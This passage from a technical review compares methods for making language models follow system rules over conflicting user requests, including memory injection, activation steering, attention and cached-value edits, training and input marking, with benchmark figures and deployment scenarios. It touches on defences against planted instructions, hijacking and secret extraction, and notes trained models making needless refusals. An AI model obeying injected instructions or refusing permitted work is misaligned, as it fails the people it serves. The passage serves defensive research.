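Liu and colleagues compared MI with a visible prompt and with contrastive activation addition (CAA), the average-difference method that Panickssery and colleagues used. In the personality tests, all three methods received the same description of a trait. The score is the intended change minus the average unintended change in other traits, so a negative score means the side effects were larger. In the dialogue tests, the requested style changed partway through a conversation of 8, 16 or 24 turns. The alignment score is the answer's match with the new style minus its match with the old.

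| Test | Model | Prompt | CAA | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality questionnaire | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.645 | 0.185 | 0.775 |
| Personality questionnaire | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.355 | 0.115 | 0.270 |
| Personality in open text | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.524 | −0.874 | −0.602 |
| Personality in open text | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.260 | −0.926 | 0.440 |
| Change of style, alignment | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.178 | 1.554 | 1.516 |
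| Change of style, alignment | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.438 | 0.526 | 0.816 |
| Change of style, quality | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.58 | 7.34 | 7.00 |
| Change of style, quality | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8.54 | 8.44 | 7.75 |

MI beat CAA in all four personality tests and beat the prompt in two. After a change of style, MI had the best alignment on Qwen3 but the lowest quality on both models. On Llama, CAA was slightly better than MI on both measures. The methods had the same information about the trait but couldn't be tuned to the same extent, since MI's heads and layers are selected in advance and a prompt has no comparable setting.

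MI can also carry longer advice. Liu and colleagues had another model distil general problem-solving hints from five examples per physics subject, with all problem text and answers removed. Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 73.9% on university physics problems without the hints, 75.4% with them in the prompt, and 76.9% with them in a memory bank.

### The cost to ordinary answers

An edit that is always on also affects prompts that need no correction. V-Steer in its usual form can't run on an ordinary exam question, because the prompt contains no conflicting rules to locate. Zeng and colleagues therefore measured the loss of accuracy with the whole-message version, which also suppresses the question. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell by 8.5 points on MMLU (general knowledge), 2.3 on IFEval, and 1.9 on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, reasoning).

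Milder suppression avoided most of the MMLU loss. The compliance figures are for short *Control Illusion* prompts in the plain layout.

| System values | User values | MMLU (%) | System compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 66.1 | 6.8 |
| × 3.5 | Unchanged | 64.2 | 42.5 |
| × 3.5 | × 0.75 | 64.2 | 60.6 |
| × 3.5 | × 0.25 | 57.6 | 82.9 |

The boost lowers MMLU by 1.9 points, and reducing the user's values to three quarters causes no measurable further loss. Reducing them further, to a quarter, lowers MMLU by another 6.6 points and raises compliance by 22.3 points. A developer who has to apply the intervention to whole messages might reasonably stop at three quarters, unless following the system rule matters more than accurate answers.

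Zeng and colleagues also ran V-Steer with its usual spans on IHEval prompts in which the system and user instructions agree, where the edit should ideally change nothing. The average score fell by 2.0 points, but gains on some tasks partly offset losses on others, and the average absolute change was 3.4 points. The largest losses were in resisting hijacking (66.2% to 57.6%) and protecting a secret (64.1% to 56.6%), the cases in which a developer would be most likely to leave the edit on as a precaution.

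Training also has side effects, such as GPT-5-Mini's lower win rate in ordinary chat. But no study has run the same capability tests on a trained model, V-Steer and a steering vector, so we can't rank the three by their side effects.

### Speed and memory

On an Nvidia H200 processor, Llama-3.1-8B took 10.3 milliseconds per token without steering, 10.4 with V-Steer and 24.7 with Zeng and colleagues' attention steering. A 500-token answer would take about 5.2 seconds with V-Steer and 12.4 with attention steering. Peak memory was about 15.4 to 15.5 gigabytes in all three cases.

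The 2.4-fold slowdown comes from writing out the full table of attention weights at every step, which SEKA and DIRECTER avoid by changing the keys. DIRECTER still runs the model a second time for some tokens, to compare steered and unsteered predictions. Kang and Kim limit these second runs by checking the two most likely words in the unsteered run. If the second word has less than half the probability of the first, no different word could pass DIRECTER's acceptance test, so the program skips the second run. Throughput fell by about 16%, or roughly 19% more time per token. That figure comes from a different set-up, but it shows that shifting attention doesn't have to double the running time.

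V-Steer's overhead comes before the model starts answering and grows with the length of the prompt. For a 10,000-token prompt, storing the full attention table for all 1,024 heads at two bytes per entry would take about 205 gigabytes. Zeng and colleagues suggest processing one layer at a time, which reduces this to 6.4 gigabytes. V-Steer uses only the attention weights at the last position, so computing just those would take about 20 megabytes.

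MI saves memory because its reminder occupies only a few layers. If a visible prompt of *T* tokens fills all *L* layers and a bank of *S* slots fills $L_c$ of them, the saving is

$$\frac{L\,T}{L_c\,S}$$

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, putting a bank in five of the 48 layers takes up 9.6 times less space if each bank has as many slots as the prompt has tokens. But MI often stores several versions of the reminder and an opposing text. With four slots per prompt token, the saving falls to 2.4 times. Liu and colleagues report savings of 6 to 118 times. The choice of layers alone can't explain the upper figure, because even a bank in a single layer would save only 48 times with one slot per prompt token.

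### The points side by side

Each row below describes the usual form of a method. MI falls between two rows because it adds entries to the cache but works by drawing attention to them. The last column shows how well the evidence supports the use named in the row, and where the evidence differs for conflicts between system and user instructions.

| Intervention point | What must be known in advance | Access required | When the edit is applied | Running cost | Best-supported use | Main failure | Strength of evidence |
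|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input marking | Which text is untrusted | The prompt only | Before the text becomes tokens | A longer prompt | Separating outside data from instructions | Users copy the mark, or the model ignores what it means | Moderate for planted instructions, slight for system–user conflicts |
| Role embeddings | The source of every token | Weights, for retraining, and the input layer | Before the first layer | Close to none; 3.9% slower with segment queries | Separating outside data from instructions | The signal fades in later layers, or the model still obeys the data | Mixed: two teams found clear gains from role vectors and a third found almost none |
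| Training | The intended ranking, with examples or checkable tasks | Weights | Before deployment | None, unless the model also learns to reason first | Safety rules, and conflicts that no program can locate | Needless refusals, and pairs of roles that training missed | Strongest: several teams, different methods and models up to GPT-5-Mini |
| Attention | The privileged span | Attention weights or cached keys | At every generated token | From about 16% lower throughput to 2.4 times slower | Emphasising an instruction that nothing opposes | The model neglects the user's task | Good without a conflict, thin with one |
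| Cached values | Both conflicting spans | The cache, and attention weights from prefill | Once, after prefill | About 1% per token, plus one analysis of the prompt | Short format rules that conflict | Lost facts and weaker task performance when spans are too wide | Large gains, but mostly from one team and on older models |
| Residual directions | Examples of the behaviour | Activations at chosen layers | At each steered token | Small: one vector addition per steered layer | Personas and tone | Incoherent or irrelevant text, and drift over many turns | Fair for personas, weak for enforcing rank |

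Developers who use a model through a company's API usually lack the access that most interventions in the table require, since such services rarely expose attention weights or the cache. They can change the wording and the marks, and sometimes pay for fine-tuning.

### A fixed formatting rule

If an application needs every answer in JSON and users don't ask for anything else, worked examples in the prompt may be enough. In Kang and Kim's mathematics test on Llama-3.1-8B, adding examples raised valid formatting to 98.9% and correct answers to 87.1%. DIRECTER, which changes the model's internal computation, did about equally well.

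Examples worked less well in long prompts. On a benchmark of instructions about lists and documents, adding examples lowered the score from 63.4 to 55.5 for lists and from 68.6 to 57.7 for a single document. DIRECTER scored 64.4 and 70.0 on those tasks, and its largest gain was on tasks with several documents (40.9 to 51.7). DIRECTER would be worth testing against a plain instruction in an application that sends long documents with each request.

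If users do ask for other formats, the developer should first try a current model with a strictly worded rule, since the best ones now follow most system rules. For an older open model, there is good evidence for using V-Steer, which beat the trained models on IHEval's format rules. But V-Steer would need a program to find the user's conflicting request in each message, and if the program can't do that reliably, a trained model is safer.

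A program can also check the format and ask for another answer. If failures were independent, three attempts would raise compliance from 83.5% to 99.6% with V-Steer, but only from 6.8% to 19% without steering. Failures cluster on difficult prompts, so retries would help less.

### A persona held over many turns

A persona written in the system prompt is the natural starting point because it is easy to inspect and change, and no other method in the October evaluation beat prompting on expression and side effects together. If the persona is too weak, an attention boost can strengthen it without new training data, as InstABoost did on the persona tasks. The developer should then test long conversations separately, because Guardieiro and colleagues' theory predicts that a fixed boost weakens as more text competes for attention.

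A steering vector needs more caution in a multi-turn conversation than in a single answer, because its effect can build up in the cache from turn to turn. PSR's good results on personality traits come from single responses, so they don't show how it behaves after many turns.

MI avoids repeating a constant push at every token, and it frees the cache space that a persona takes up. Llama-3.1-8B stores 256 keys and 256 values of 128 entries for each token, or 131,072 bytes at two bytes per entry. In one conversation, a 200-token persona therefore takes about 26 megabytes, which is small compared with the more than 15 gigabytes for the running model. The saving becomes important when a server holds a thousand conversations with a thousand different personas, because the persona descriptions would take 26 gigabytes. If all the conversations use the same persona, the server can also save space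 by sharing its cache entries between them.

Liu and colleagues' personality scores come from questionnaire items and short pieces of open text, so they are weak evidence about persistence. The dialogue test comes closer to measuring it. On Qwen3, MI weakened in longer conversations but still outperformed the prompt. Its alignment was 0.651 in the 24-turn conversations and averaged 0.816 over all lengths, compared with 0.344 and 0.438 for the prompt.

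### A rule updated while user facts must survive

Suppose a shop's assistant has been offering refunds within 60 days, and the limit changes to 30 days during a conversation. The customer has already given an order number and a delivery date. The assistant has to drop the old limit but keep the order number and delivery date.

The simplest repair is to state the new limit in a line after the latest turn and specify that it replaces the old one. Such appended corrections worked reliably in Bojie Li's tests, and they leave the facts unchanged. The application should add the line as a system message, not as user text, because a customer could type the same sentence. This option is also the easiest to test and works through an ordinary API.

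If the model still applies the old limit, a developer with access to the cache could suppress it. The edit should cover only the words that state the old limit, to protect the order number and the date. Halving the cached values for those words would be a sensible first setting.

MI leaves the conversation's own cache entries unchanged, which should help the model recall facts from the conversation. But when a chosen head gives half its attention to the memory bank, the customer's order number gets half its former weight in that head. Liu and colleagues scored how well each answer matched the new style and how good the answer was, and a model could do well on both with the wrong order number. Their prompting baseline, "prompt-init", seems to put its guidance at the start of the conversation, so MI's lead on Qwen3 may not hold against a correction placed at the end.

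A test for this application would change the limit at several points in the conversation and put the order number sometimes before the old rule and sometimes right beside it. An answer would count as correct only if it applied the 30-day limit to the right order and the right date. Separate averages for compliance and recall could both look good while many answers failed on one or the other. If each average were 90%, between 80% and 90% of answers would be fully correct.
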